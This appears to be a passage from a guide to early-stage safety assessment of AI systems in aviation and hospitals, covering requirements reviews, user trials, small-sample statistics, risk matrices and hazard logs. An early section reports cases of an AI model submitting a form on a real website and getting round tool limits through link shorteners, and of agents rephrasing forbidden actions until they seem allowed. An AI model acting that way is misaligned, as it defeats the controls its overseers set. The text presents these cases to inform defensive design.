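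*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers rely on small changes in input causing small changes in output, whereas a slight change of wording can greatly change a language model's response. Agents, AI systems that plan and carry out several steps, add another difficulty because they act on text they have written themselves. An agent may reject a forbidden action, then rephrase the action several times until it no longer treats it as forbidden. A team reading the design would find the rule against the action but could not tell whether the agent would follow it.

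Even a model's developer discovers some of this behaviour only by running the model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, or worked around restrictions on access to data. The company says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

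A design team cannot use these cases to estimate its own product's failure rate, because behaviour depends on the task. After earlier and more serious incidents in cybersecurity exercises, Anthropic judged that the same behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack. The team can still copy the remedy of removing web access, which works without anyone having to predict which website the model would misuse.

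Such limits need their own hazard analysis. In some of the cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. If an agent must never send a form, a written instruction or a block on only one route is weak protection. The designers should enforce the rule in software outside the model, and the HAZOP group should ask how else the agent could send one.

The model may also be replaced between assessment and launch. IET recommends configuration management, which means controlling every version of the hardware, software, data and outside code. For a language model, the team should also record the standing instructions and the tools the model can use. It should note which version produced each test result, so that it knows which tests to repeat when a replacement triggers a reassessment.

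Some findings still apply after the AI model is replaced. If an assistant drafts emails to patients and software prevents it from sending them, that protection works with any model. But the team has to measure the share of drafts with a wrong dose again, and also check which drafts contain the errors. Suppose the old model made errors in 20 of 1,000 test drafts and the new one does so in 10, but 8 of those 10 are in drafts that the old model got right. Doctors who have learned where the old model went wrong will not know to look for those eight errors. The team can find them before launch by running both models on the same 1,000 cases and comparing the results case by case.

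## Checking the design with requirements and user trials

Comparing two models on the same 1,000 drafts shows where each goes wrong, but not whether a doctor would notice the errors. The assessment team has to involve people to learn how they will work with a system, and can start doing so long before the system exists. The table lists the main methods in order of realism. Most of the stages and effort figures come from Stroeve and colleagues, who recorded how much work went into their runway sequencing assistant.

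| Method | Earliest stage | Cost | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | Human readiness 1 | 1 day, 6 people | Have the designers dealt with this requirement? |
| Focus group | Human readiness 3 | 5 days, 10 people, including the walk-throughs | What do users need, and what would they let the AI do? |
| Scenario walk-through | Human readiness 3 | Included above | Does the design make sense in a particular situation? |
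| Mock-up with a hidden human playing the AI | Technology readiness 2 | A mock-up, a script and someone to play the AI | How do users respond to a given output? |
| Part-task trial | Human readiness 4 | A simple prototype and short sessions | How well do users do one piece of the job? |
| Full human-in-the-loop simulation | Human readiness 5 | 90 days, 8 people | Can users do the whole job with the system? |

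Assuming everyone worked full time, the simulation took 720 person-days and the review took 6. Running a simulation with licensed pilots or controllers may take only a week, but preparing it and analysing the results can each take months. The team should therefore start with the methods that take less work, so that simple problems, such as a message that is too long to read, are found before the simulation.

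### The HAIQU questionnaire

In a requirements review, the team checks whether the design meets each requirement on a list of human-factors requirements. HAIQU, the Human-AI Teaming Questionnaire, is a web app for doing this in aviation, with 180 requirements in eight areas.

HAIQU comes from HAIKU, a European research project that developed AI assistants for cockpits, control towers and airports. Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024), in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, described an early version with 160 questions. They started with the requirements that European air traffic projects already used and added questions about trust, explanations and AI failure. Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, reviewed seven decades of human-factors research and published a list of 165 requirements, 51 of them shared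 with EASA's guidance. The HAIQU app is based on that list.

| Area | Requirements in the 2025 list | Example of what reviewers ask |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Do users take part in hazard reviews such as HAZOP? |
| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | If the AI hands back control unexpectedly, does the person know enough to take over safely? |
| Sense-making | 44 | Can the person see which data the AI ignored? |
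| Communication | 21 | Does the user know the limits of the AI's language abilities? |
| Teamworking | 11 | Are there enough skilled people to recover if the AI fails? |
| Errors and failure management | 13 | Have users seen examples of wrong AI advice in training? |
| Competencies and training | 18 | What new skills will users need? |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | How will the system affect staffing and wellbeing? |

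(The numbers for the separate areas add up to 167, although Kirwan gives the total as 165.)

The app selects requirements according to the design's technology readiness and EASA level of automation. For example, who has the final say in a negotiation matters only if the AI can negotiate. At technology readiness levels 1 and 2, the most important questions are about roles and responsibilities. Sense-making becomes central at levels 3 and 4, and errors and failures at levels 5 and 6. Reviewers normally leave the last two areas until level 7, but Kirwan advises looking at staffing earlier because it can stop a project. For the sequencing assistant, at EASA level 2A and technology readiness levels 5 to 6, 95 of the 180 requirements applied.

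Kirwan and colleagues recommend that a human-factors specialist lead the review, with the designer, an AI developer, and a user who has tried the concept in a mock-up or simulation. For each requirement, the group records "yes", "no", "not applicable" or "to be decided", and gives a reason. The main benefit of the review is the list of changes it produces. One HAIKU assistant helps a lone pilot recover from a sudden shock by directing attention to the right instruments. Its review raised 27 issues, including how the display should show whether the AI is on and whether spoken directions should back up the visual ones.

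### What a "yes" is worth

A "yes" from the design team shows what the designers intend or believe. Someone can check against the design whether users can switch the AI off, but the designers cannot know whether users will notice its mistakes without user trials. There is also little time to look for evidence during the review, since going through 95 requirements in an eight-hour day leaves about five minutes for each.

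Kirwan published some of the answers for three HAIKU assistants, including the sequencing assistant. The answer to whether people can detect the AI's errors and step in was "yes", because participants in the simulations had noticed when something was wrong. But this doesn't show how many errors, if any, they missed. Stroeve and colleagues wrote in 2026 that detection of the sequencing assistant's errors had yet to be tested.

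Another question was whether users trust the AI without over-trusting it, and whether they learn to recognise its malfunctions. The answer was again "yes", and the reason given was that pilots and controllers knew they were using prototypes. That will no longer be true once a product is in service. According to the same entry, nobody had taught them to recognise malfunctions, so the "yes" was wrong for that part of the question.

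The team can avoid this by recording whether each "yes" is supported by a plan, a feature already in the design, or a trial result. It should split questions that cover two things at once. If a "yes" is supported only by a plan, the team should add the requirement to the list for the next trial. The 2024 review did this for the assistant's alerts, noting that the next simulation had to test whether they followed human-factors guidance.

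When a team checks a design against requirements, a "no" is often more reliable than a "yes". For example, the team can see without a trial that the screen does not show how uncertain the AI is. But the share of "yes" answers is a poor overall score, because one missing safeguard can matter more than several good colour choices.

### Involving users before the AI works

In a focus group, users discuss what works well today, what causes trouble and what they would want from a new system. The results can be specific. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié and Kebir (2026) used structured workshops with expert controllers to set limits for a digital assistant. These covered which tasks controllers would delegate, when control should pass between person and machine, how far ahead the assistant should show its plans,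 and which explanations it should give.

Focus groups are weaker at predicting behaviour. A controller may sincerely plan to switch an assistant off now and then to stay in practice, but then keep it on during every busy shift. This is the envisioned-world problem again, since users are describing work they have never done.

A scenario walk-through makes the discussion more concrete by giving users a situation with a goal, limited resources and something going wrong. Dekker and Woods ran this kind of session when they asked controllers about an aircraft with a failed radio. A whiteboard or a few drawings of the screen are enough to run one.

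Kirwan and colleagues chose scenarios using SHELL, a model that divides the influences on human performance into procedures, equipment, surroundings and people. For the control tower, they asked what would happen if the link between the AI and the screen failed, or if one controller took over from another while the AI was changing the landing order. The second scenario led them to propose a short briefing on the AI during each handover. A walk-through can reveal a missing step like this, but people with time to talk may handle a situation much better than they would at work.

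In the "Wizard of Oz" method, participants use a mock-up that looks like a working AI while a hidden person produces its output. This lets users respond in real time before there is a model. HAIKU used the method for a system to coordinate drones and air taxis when the system was at technology level 2 and had no AI yet.

When a hidden person supplies the AI's answers in a mock-up, the team can decide when the advice will be wrong and see what users do. The hidden person needs a script and a fixed delay for each answer. Otherwise, they may correct a mistake that the real AI would make, or take longer than the software would. Even with a good script, the mock-up shows only how users respond to a wrong answer, not how often the finished model will give one.

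### Trials with a working prototype

In a part-task trial, users repeat one piece of the job, such as deciding whether to accept a suggested landing order. The West Point experiment on recognising aircraft was a part-task trial. Each decision took seconds, so the researchers could collect many from each cadet. The weakness is that users can give the task their full attention, whereas a controller at work is also talking to pilots.

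A full human-in-the-loop simulation adds back the users' other tasks. Users work in a realistic copy of their workplace, and their actions affect what happens next. If a controller accepts a bad landing order, the aircraft get too close and the controller has to deal with it. The team can also include dangerous situations too rare to wait for in real operations. Stroeve and colleagues note that simulations can uncover problems that other methods missed.

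Most simulations are too short to show how habits change. Kirwan suggests running some for months rather than days or weeks, to see how people's relationship with an AI develops and when they become complacent. That would address a major gap in the evidence on overreliance, but few projects could spare professional pilots or controllers for so long.

### How much can eight users show?

Simulations with professionals tend to be small. Those for the three HAIKU assistants had between 5 and 12 participants. If a confusing message misleads 10% of users, a simulation with eight participants has a 57% chance of revealing the problem at least once, because the chance that all eight avoid it is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

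A related calculation shows what the team can conclude when nobody fails. It looks for the highest failure rate, *p*, that would still give eight successes in a row 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)⁸ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.31

At 95% confidence, eight users without a failure are therefore still compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

| Users, each tested once | Chance of seeing a problem that affects 10% of users | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures (95% confidence) |
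|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 45% |
| 8 | 57% | 31% |
| 12 | 72% | 22% |
| 29 | 95% | 10% |
| 300 | Almost 100% | 1% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 0.1% |

For about 30 users or more, the last column is roughly 3 divided by the number of users. So showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, or more than 4,700 if there is one failure.

Small trials are good at finding common problems. A fault that affects half of all users has a 99.6% chance of appearing in a trial with eight users, and one user's confusion can justify changing a screen. But a team that sees no failures in a small trial cannot conclude that failures are rare.

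The earlier requirement that radiologists find at least 70% of the bleeds missed by the head-scan tool shows how this affects planning. If eight radiologists each face one such bleed and all find it, the result falls just short, because it is compatible with a miss rate of 31% and the requirement allows only 30%. Nine out of nine would be enough. If one radiologist misses the bleed, the team needs 13 successes out of 14.

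### Why repeated trials count for less

Testing the same eight people many times provides less evidence than the number of trials suggests, because a careful controller is likely to be careful every time. Suppose eight controllers each face 20 wrong suggestions and reject all of them. If those 160 trials were independent, they would put an upper limit of about 2% on the failure rate. They are not independent, so the results don't support a limit that low.

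In an extreme case, suppose 10% of controllers never check the AI and the other 90% always do. Across all controllers, 10% of wrong suggestions get through. A group of eight has a 43% chance of containing only controllers who always check, and that group would complete all 160 trials without a miss. If every controller instead had a 10% chance of missing each wrong suggestion, the chance of 160 trials without a miss would be about 1 in 20 million.

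Statisticians often correct for similarity among one person's results by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials per person and *r* is how similar one person's results are to each other, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If eight people complete 20 trials each and *r* = 0.2, the 160 trials count as about 33 independent ones. If *r* = 1, they count as only eight. The team rarely knows *r* in advance, so recruiting more people is usually better than testing the same people for longer.

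Repetition also changes how people behave. Once a controller has caught one wrong suggestion, they may check the next ones more carefully, so the first wrong suggestion each person sees is the most informative. The team should report the results for it separately.

### Why trials need seeded errors

If the AI works well, a short trial may contain no mistakes for users to catch. Suppose eight users each receive 20 suggestions, and the AI is wrong 1% of the time. The team can expect one or two mistakes, and there is a 20% chance of none. Even if a mistake occurs, it may be harmless or obvious. The team can solve this by seeding errors, which lets it decide what the mistakes are and when they appear. Stroeve and colleagues recommend adding seeded errors to further simulations of the sequencing assistant.

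The seeded errors should include both wrong suggestions and missing warnings. The team should mix them with correct suggestions that look surprising, to check that users do not reject anything unusual.

Interviews after a trial can reveal slow displays and unclear symbols, but they cannot replace tests with seeded errors, because users cannot report mistakes they missed. The controllers in the sequencing assistant's simulation liked it as an extra safety net, but that is weak evidence of whether they would notice its errors, and liking a tool could even make people check it less.

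Seeded errors can damage trust if the team handles them badly. Many of the pilots and controllers in the HAIKU trials said one serious mistake would permanently destroy their trust in such a tool. As with reliance drills, the team should therefore tell participants afterwards which mistakes it planted.

### Examining AI agents as trainee controllers

Human judgement is also useful for testing AI that acts by itself. NATS, which provides air traffic control in the UK, worked with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute to put two AI agents through an assessment for trainee controllers. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe the study in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*. The agents directed the simulated traffic alone, so "human-in-the-loop" here refers to the instructors who judged them.

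The assessment came from NATS's five-month Basic course, whose content follows the regulator's requirements. In 15 workshops, controllers and instructors decided which parts could apply to a machine. They kept safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring areas of airspace. They left out radio communication and human factors, which includes how a trainee copes with mistakes.

Each agent directed traffic in three half-hour exercises that the researchers had held back for testing. Instructors graded each skill on a four-point scale and explained their grades in writing. A certified assessor then used these reports to judge each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. An agent could pass only if every skill was satisfactory.

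The agent Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts. Falcon searches for efficient flight paths with an optimisation algorithm.

| Agent and date | Skills judged satisfactory | Skills judged unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

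Neither agent passed, and the safety grades show why the instructors were needed. Aircraft on the course must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Falcon never broke this rule, so an automatic count of violations would have given it a perfect score. But trainees must also give instructions that would still keep aircraft apart if a pilot responded slowly, the weather changed or no further instruction followed. The assessor found several situations in which Falcon had not done this, and made the same criticism of Hawk.

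The written reports also helped the developers. After the first round, the assessor wrote that Hawk seemed to make short-term plans without always considering the bigger picture. The developers changed Hawk to identify conflicts earlier, and the second report noted that it now moved aircraft into position in good time. However, both rounds appear to have used the same three exercises, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new traffic.

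Carvell and colleagues checked whether instructors would agree by having at least seven of them grade each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means they put the runs in the same order and 0 means no relationship. This is much better than chance, but a borderline grade could still depend on who gives it. The instructors were about as consistent for agents as for people.

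The researchers also replayed trainees' instructions in their own simulator to see whether aircraft followed the same paths as in the college's simulator. In each exercise, at least 92% of aircraft stayed within half the separation distances of those paths, and the researchers checked the others by hand. Even a faithful copy of a training exercise is simpler than real traffic, though. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, explain that the simulator can vary climb rates, speeds and pilots' response times, because an agent trained on aircraft that always behave the same way may do badly with real ones. They leave rare events such as radio failures to future work.

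Three exercises are also very few. Even if an agent made no mistakes in them, its true failure rate on such exercises could be as high as 63%. Instructors can draw wider conclusions about a human trainee because they have watched the trainee for months and a person's abilities tend to go together. An agent might handle a difficult crossing perfectly and then fail at something no trainee would get wrong. Neither Hawk nor Falcon is a learned model, so the study does not show how well the assessment would reveal a learned model's weaknesses.

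## Rating the risks and stating what has been shown

A team that knows only that an agent's failure rate is below 63% can say little about likelihood in a hazard table. Most organisations still want a rating, because they have to decide which hazards to deal with first. They usually get it from a risk matrix, a grid with severity on one axis and likelihood on the other.

### How a risk matrix works

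Health services across the UK use versions of the same matrix. One is BSO's *Model matrix* (2026), from a support organisation for health and social care in Northern Ireland. Staff first define the risk as a harmful consequence, then score its severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 each and multiply the two scores. ELFT's *Risk Grading Matrix* (2022), from an NHS trust in east London, adds example frequencies.

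| Severity | 1: once in 100 years | 2: once in 10 years | 3: once a year | 4: once a month | 5: once in 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: death | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 4: long-term disability | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 3: 4 to 15 extra days in hospital | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 2: 1 to 3 extra days in hospital | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 1: little or no treatment needed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

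BSO grades scores of 1 to 3 as low, 4 to 6 as moderate, 8 to 12 as high and 15 to 25 as extreme. Managers use the grade to decide who should handle the risk and how soon.

The likelihood score is for the harm, not for the error that might lead to it. Analysts often confuse the two. Tiusanen's *An approach for the assessment of safety risks* (2014) reviews four projects on automated machines in mines and container terminals. In the first, the teams were unsure whether they were rating the probability of the harm or of the event that might cause it, and the same confusion recurred in later projects. The two probabilities differ greatly for an AI that gives advice, because a person may catch a wrong answer and some wrong answers do no harm.

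Tiusanen also concluded that teams should rate each risk twice, once without safeguards and once with the planned ones. At the design stage, the rating with safeguards is a forecast, because nobody has built or tested them yet.

### Fixed limits and comparisons with today

A rating is useful only if the team has agreed on what is acceptable. Stroeve and colleagues distinguish absolute criteria, which set a fixed level of performance, from relative criteria, which compare the new system with an existing one. A matrix with some cells marked "unacceptable" is an absolute criterion. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists a relative criterion, "no worse than a baseline", among the common types of safety argument.

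For the head-scan tool, the limit of 15% of bleeds going unnoticed was an absolute criterion. A relative criterion would be that radiologists with the tool miss no more bleeds than they do today. This is easier to explain to patients, but it requires measuring how many bleeds are missed today, and many hospitals may not know. A relative criterion can also set too low a standard where current practice is poor. The total number of misses can stay the same while the harm moves to different people, for example if the tool finds more bleeds in older patients and fewer in younger ones.

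Comparisons have an advantage early on because some unknowns cancel out. Suppose a team tests two screen designs with the same model, and users miss half as many seeded errors with one as with the other. That design should let through about half as many real errors, whatever the model's error rate, as long as the seeded errors resemble the real ones.

### What is wrong with matrices

The scores in a matrix are ranks, so multiplying them can mislead. On ELFT's scale, an event in band 5 happens about 9,000 times as often as one in band 1, but its likelihood score is only five times as high. A death once in a century and a scratch every four days both score 5 after multiplication. ELFT warns that the scores are not a precise measure of risk.

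*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. A matrix can also give the same rating to very different risks. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* explains that if each band on both axes covers a factor of ten, the risks within a single cell can differ by a factor of 100.

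Cox's most serious finding is that a matrix can do worse than chance when severe harms are rare and mild ones common. Suppose severity and frequency both run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as "high", and the two always add up to 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.7 and frequency 0.05 is rated "medium" because only its severity is high, and its risk is 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is rated "low" because neither is high, but its risk is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14, four times as large. In this example, every "medium" hazard carries less risk than every "low" one.

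Severe harms are often rare, because organisations work hardest to prevent them. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, therefore tested Cox's argument using Canadian data on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer. Risks rated "low" differed by a factor of 1,000, but every risk rated "medium" was larger than every risk rated "low". The researchers found wrong rankings only after adding invented infections that fitted the pattern of the real ones. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them.

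Analysts can also change a rating by describing the hazard differently. Suppose a serious error occurs once a month. That frequency is band 4 on a scale from NHSCFA, the NHS's counter-fraud authority. With a severity of 4, the error scores 16, which BSO would grade as extreme. If the team divides the error into four equally common types, each occurs once every four months and falls into band 2. The team now has four risks that score 8, all graded only "high", although the system has not changed. The Ministry of Defence calls this "accident splitting". It is hard to avoid altogether because, as *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) points out, there is no single correct level of detail.

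*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 such problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* strongly recommends matrices because they are easy to use and allow very different risks to be compared. Both positions have merit, but a quantitative method needs numbers, and early in a design there may be hardly any. The Ministry of Defence suggests a sensible compromise, using the matrix early as a coarse filter but never as a test of whether a system meets a numerical target. A matrix also covers only one hazard at a time. Twenty hazards that each cause one injury a year add up to an injury about every 18 days, so the team has to consider the total risk as well.

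### What missing data does to a rating

Suppose a team is planning an AI tool, not yet built, that will recommend drug doses to hospital doctors 200 times a day. The team thinks that between 0.1% and 2% of the recommendations will be wrong, and that doctors will miss between 5% and 50% of the wrong ones. The number of unnoticed errors per day is 200 × the share of recommendations that are wrong × the share of those that doctors miss.

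| | Doctors miss 5% of the errors | Doctors miss 50% of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of recommendations are wrong | 0.01 a day, or one in 100 days | 0.1 a day, or one in 10 days |
| 2% of recommendations are wrong | 0.2 a day, or one in 5 days | 2 a day |

The highest figure, two errors a day, is 200 times the lowest, one in 100 days. On NHSCFA's scale, the lowest falls into band 2 (at least once a year) and the highest into band 5 (at least once a week). If every unnoticed error caused a long-term disability, the score could be from 8 to 20. A group that has to choose one cell may well settle on band 3, for a score of 12. A manager who sees "12, high" cannot tell whether the team measured the likelihood or picked a middle value between two guesses.

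Many unnoticed errors would do no lasting harm, so the share that would is a third unknown. If between 1% and 10% of unnoticed errors cause a disability, the estimate ranges from one disability every 27 years to one every five days, which covers all five bands.

The rating also depends on whether the team counts errors per recommendation or per day. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives an example scale for AI whose lowest likelihood level is a chance below 1%. The chance that any one recommendation is both wrong and unnoticed is between 0.005% and 1%, so almost the whole range would get the lowest rating. But with 200 recommendations a day, a chance just under 1% means nearly two unnoticed errors a day. Scales in words have the same weakness. In the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, a "low" likelihood means that something could occur but usually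 will not, and an unnoticed error in any one recommendation fits that description even at 1%.

The Ministry of Defence suggests drawing error bars on the matrix to show uncertainty. When Stroeve and colleagues cannot decide between two grades, they give both. The range for the dose tool covers several bands, so it is clearer to leave the likelihood score blank and write down the range and the assumptions behind it.

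### Which unknown to measure first

The share of recommendations that are wrong is uncertain by a factor of 20, and the share of those that doctors miss by a factor of 10. Measuring the error rate would reduce the overall range from a factor of 200 to about 10, while measuring the doctors' misses would leave a factor of 20. Once there is a model, the error rate is also easier to measure, because the team can run the model on past cases for which pharmacists have established the right dose. If the model makes three errors in 3,000 of these cases, its true error rate on such cases is probably between 0.02% and 0.3% (95% confidence). If there is no model yet, the team can start by measuring how often doctors miss errors seeded in a mock-up.

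Suppose the hospital will tolerate at most one unnoticed error in 30 days. If more than 0.33% of recommendations are wrong, the tool will exceed this limit even if doctors miss only 5% of the errors. If doctors miss more than 17% of the errors, it will exceed the limit even if only 0.1% of recommendations are wrong. The hospital could therefore reject the design after a bad result for either rate, provided the other is within its assumed range, but it would need good results for both before accepting it. Even with an error rate of 0.1%, there would be an unnoticed error every ten days if doctors missed half the errors.

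Yu, Hulse and Irshad (2024), in *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation*, explain that engineers often consider the failure rate of ordinary software impossible to quantify, because its failures come from design mistakes rather than wear. An AI model's performance, however, is statistical, so testers can measure how often it fails. But many of the expected hazards come from situations that nobody considered in training, which past cases may not include.

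### Substitutes for data

Until a team has something to measure, it can use expert estimates, figures from similar systems or a simulation model. Each depends on an assumption that the team should write down next to the number.

Experts who estimate risks assume that their experience applies to the new system. A pharmacist who has checked doctors' prescriptions for twenty years knows which mistakes doctors make, but an AI may make different ones. The Ministry of Defence adds that experts who know the matrix may choose lower estimates, consciously or not, so that a risk attracts less attention from managers. The team should therefore ask the experts for frequencies before anyone looks at the matrix. It should also ask each expert separately for the lowest and highest plausible values, because a group discussion tends to produce one figure that looks more certain than it is.

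A team that borrows figures from a similar system assumes that the users, the task and the kind of error are similar enough. The trials of overreliance show how much these matter. The West Point cadets rarely switched to a wrong AI answer on easier pictures, but inexperienced radiologists usually gave a wrong rating after a wrong suggestion. An estimate of the doctors' misses based on only one of those studies could fall near either end of the range, or outside it.

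A simulation model lets a team study interactions among many uncertain factors. In agent-based modelling, which Stroeve and colleagues consider usable from technology readiness level 2, a program represents each person and machine as a separate actor that follows its own rules. Such a model can reveal combinations of events that the team had not thought of, but only if they arise from behaviours that were programmed into it. For example, if the programmers assume that doctors read every warning, the model cannot show patients being harmed because a doctor ignored one.

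Simulations can also make a guess look like a measurement. For the dose tool, a team might have a computer pick many random values from the two ranges and count how often the result stays within one unnoticed error in 30 days. If every value in each range is equally likely, the answer is about 1%. If small values are more likely, so that an error rate between 0.1% and 0.2% is as probable as one between 1% and 2%, the answer is about 10%. The team has no data in either case, and the tenfold difference comes entirely from how it chose to pick the numbers. The model is more trustworthy for finding out which unknown matters most.

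### Which conclusions an early assessment supports

Because ratings are so uncertain, the written conclusions matter more than the scores. The team can sort them by the evidence each one needs.

| Conclusion | What would support it | Within reach early? |
|---|---|---|
| This hazard is possible | A plausible chain of events that the design does not prevent | Yes |
| The design needs this requirement | A possible hazard with serious harm and no adequate safeguard | Yes |
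| This design is unfit | A conflict between the design and an agreed criterion | Yes, if the conflict is visible in the documents |
| No serious hazard remains | A complete list of hazards, and proof that every safeguard works | No |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 recommendations are wrong | About 3,000 independent cases without an error, using the finished model | No |
| Users will cope | Trials with representative users, a normal workload and seeded errors, then monitoring in service | No |

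As the fire at the fertiliser plant showed, even a long list of hazards from experts does not prove that no serious hazard remains. Years of operation would not prove this either, but they would support a narrower claim about the hazards that people had looked for.

### Why an early "no" is stronger than an early "yes"

A design has to meet all of its essential requirements, so a team can reject it after finding one it fails. To accept it, the team would need evidence on every requirement, and on hazards nobody has thought of. An acceptance can also stop being correct whenever the model, the users or the workload changes, while a rejection is likely to stay correct for longer. If the drawings contain no data link between the insulin pump and the glucose drip, for example, the finished pump will not have one unless somebody changes the design.

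A critic could object that a decision to reject a design may rest on imagined hazards. A nervous team can imagine a serious hazard in any design, and without a running system no one can disprove it. Rejecting a good design also does harm. If the dose tool would have prevented more overdoses than it caused, rejecting it means more patients receive overdoses.

An imagined hazard shows only that a hazard is possible and that the design may need a requirement. To call a design unfit, the team has to point to a fact about the design and a criterion agreed in advance, both of which the designers can check. For example, if the team says that doctors have ten seconds to check a dose but need thirty, designers who disagree can time some doctors with a mock-up. The judgment also applies only to the version assessed, so the designers can respond by allowing more time.

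This reply only partly answers the objection, because some facts about a design are really estimates. A "no" that depends on a guess about how severe the harm would be is much weaker than one based on a missing data link, and the report should show which kind it is. Besides "yes" and "no", Stroeve and colleagues allow a verdict that there is too little certainty to decide. The team then looks for better data or methods, or asks for a redesign if the uncertainty affects many scenarios.

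### Writing a hazard log entry

A hazard log is a running record of each hazard, its safeguards, its owner and the evidence still needed. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers' logs to track each hazard from detection through risk evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with version control or timestamps. However, NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that the present standards do not adequately address the risks of AI, and its focus groups wanted stronger monitoring after launch. A team should therefore add fields to its log for the model version and the missing evidence.

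This invented entry concerns a drug cleared by the kidneys, so the safe dose depends on how well they work.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool recommends too high a dose, and the doctor accepts it |
| Possible cause | The tool uses a kidney test from before the patient's condition worsened |
| Possible harm | Overdose with long-term disability (severity 4) |
| Safeguards in the design | The doctor approves each dose; separate software blocks doses above the drug's maximum |
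| Likelihood | Not rated; between one unnoticed error in 100 days and two a day, for wrong doses of all kinds |
| Basis | Team's estimates; no model and no user trial |
| Missing evidence | Error rate on 3,000 past cases; share of seeded errors that doctors notice |
| Owner | The hospital's chief pharmacist |
| Needed by | Before any use with patients |
| Model version | None yet |
| Status | Open |

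The owner should be someone with the authority to get the work done, because an entry that belongs to "the project team" can easily stay open forever. Leaving out the likelihood has a precedent in *Hazards for the Implementation and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, where Harrison, Despotou and Arvanitis deliberately excluded it from their hazard table for AI in health care. The team can still rank its entries by severity and by the number of independent safeguards between the error and the patient, since it can find both in the design. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* similarly suggests rating vulnerability when likelihood is too uncertain.

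### Turning assumptions into requirements

Some assumptions in the team's register become requirements. Stroeve and colleagues give the example of a simulation that assumes a failure rate for a communication link. If the simulated system performs acceptably, that rate can become the maximum the designers may allow.

For the dose tool, the team might assume that kidney results are never more than 24 hours old. This becomes a requirement that the tool refuse to recommend a dose if the latest result is older. Assumptions about people are harder to turn into requirements, because a designer cannot specify that doctors will pay attention. The assumption that doctors will notice 95% of wrong doses therefore has to become a target for a trial, with a plan for what happens if doctors fall short of it, such as a second check by a pharmacist.

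### When to reassess, and who should review

The team should also decide in advance what would reopen the assessment. "If circumstances change significantly" is too vague, because nobody will know when to act. For the dose tool, the triggers could be:

- the supplier changes the model, the data it uses or the screen;
- tests or monitoring show that more than 0.33% of recommendations are wrong;
- the hospital wants to use the tool for children or on a new kind of ward;
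- the tool makes more than 300 recommendations a day, or the ward loses its pharmacist;
- someone reports an error that matches no entry in the log.

Each trigger needs a person to watch for it and a note of which entries to reopen when it occurs. A new model, for example, would mean reopening the entry on the error rate, but not the finding that kidney results can be out of date.

People outside the design team should review the log, because designers know what they meant the system to do and may read that intention into the documents. The reviewers should report to whoever approves the project, not to the manager who has to finish it on time. It also helps if they rate a sample of hazards before seeing the team's ratings. Cox notes that different users of a matrix may give opposite ratings to the same risk, so a disagreement can reveal an assumption the two groups do not share.

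### A safety argument with its gaps marked

The log records hazards one by one. To explain why the whole system should be safe enough, engineers write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and update it until the system is retired, so gaps are normal at the design stage.

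The main claim for the dose tool might be that it is safe enough to use on adult wards. The table lists the claims needed to support it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The tool cannot recommend more than a drug's maximum dose | The design includes a fixed limit in separate software | Unproven until someone tests the software |
| The tool uses only recent kidney results | The designers have accepted the requirement | Unproven until they build and test it |
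| At most one wrong dose in 30 days goes unnoticed | None | Unproven; needs the error rate and a user trial |
| The team has found the important hazards | HAZOP and STPA with doctors, a pharmacist and a data scientist | Partly supported; no method can prove it |
| Doctors can manage if the tool stops working | They prescribe without it today | Supported for now; may weaken as they lose practice |

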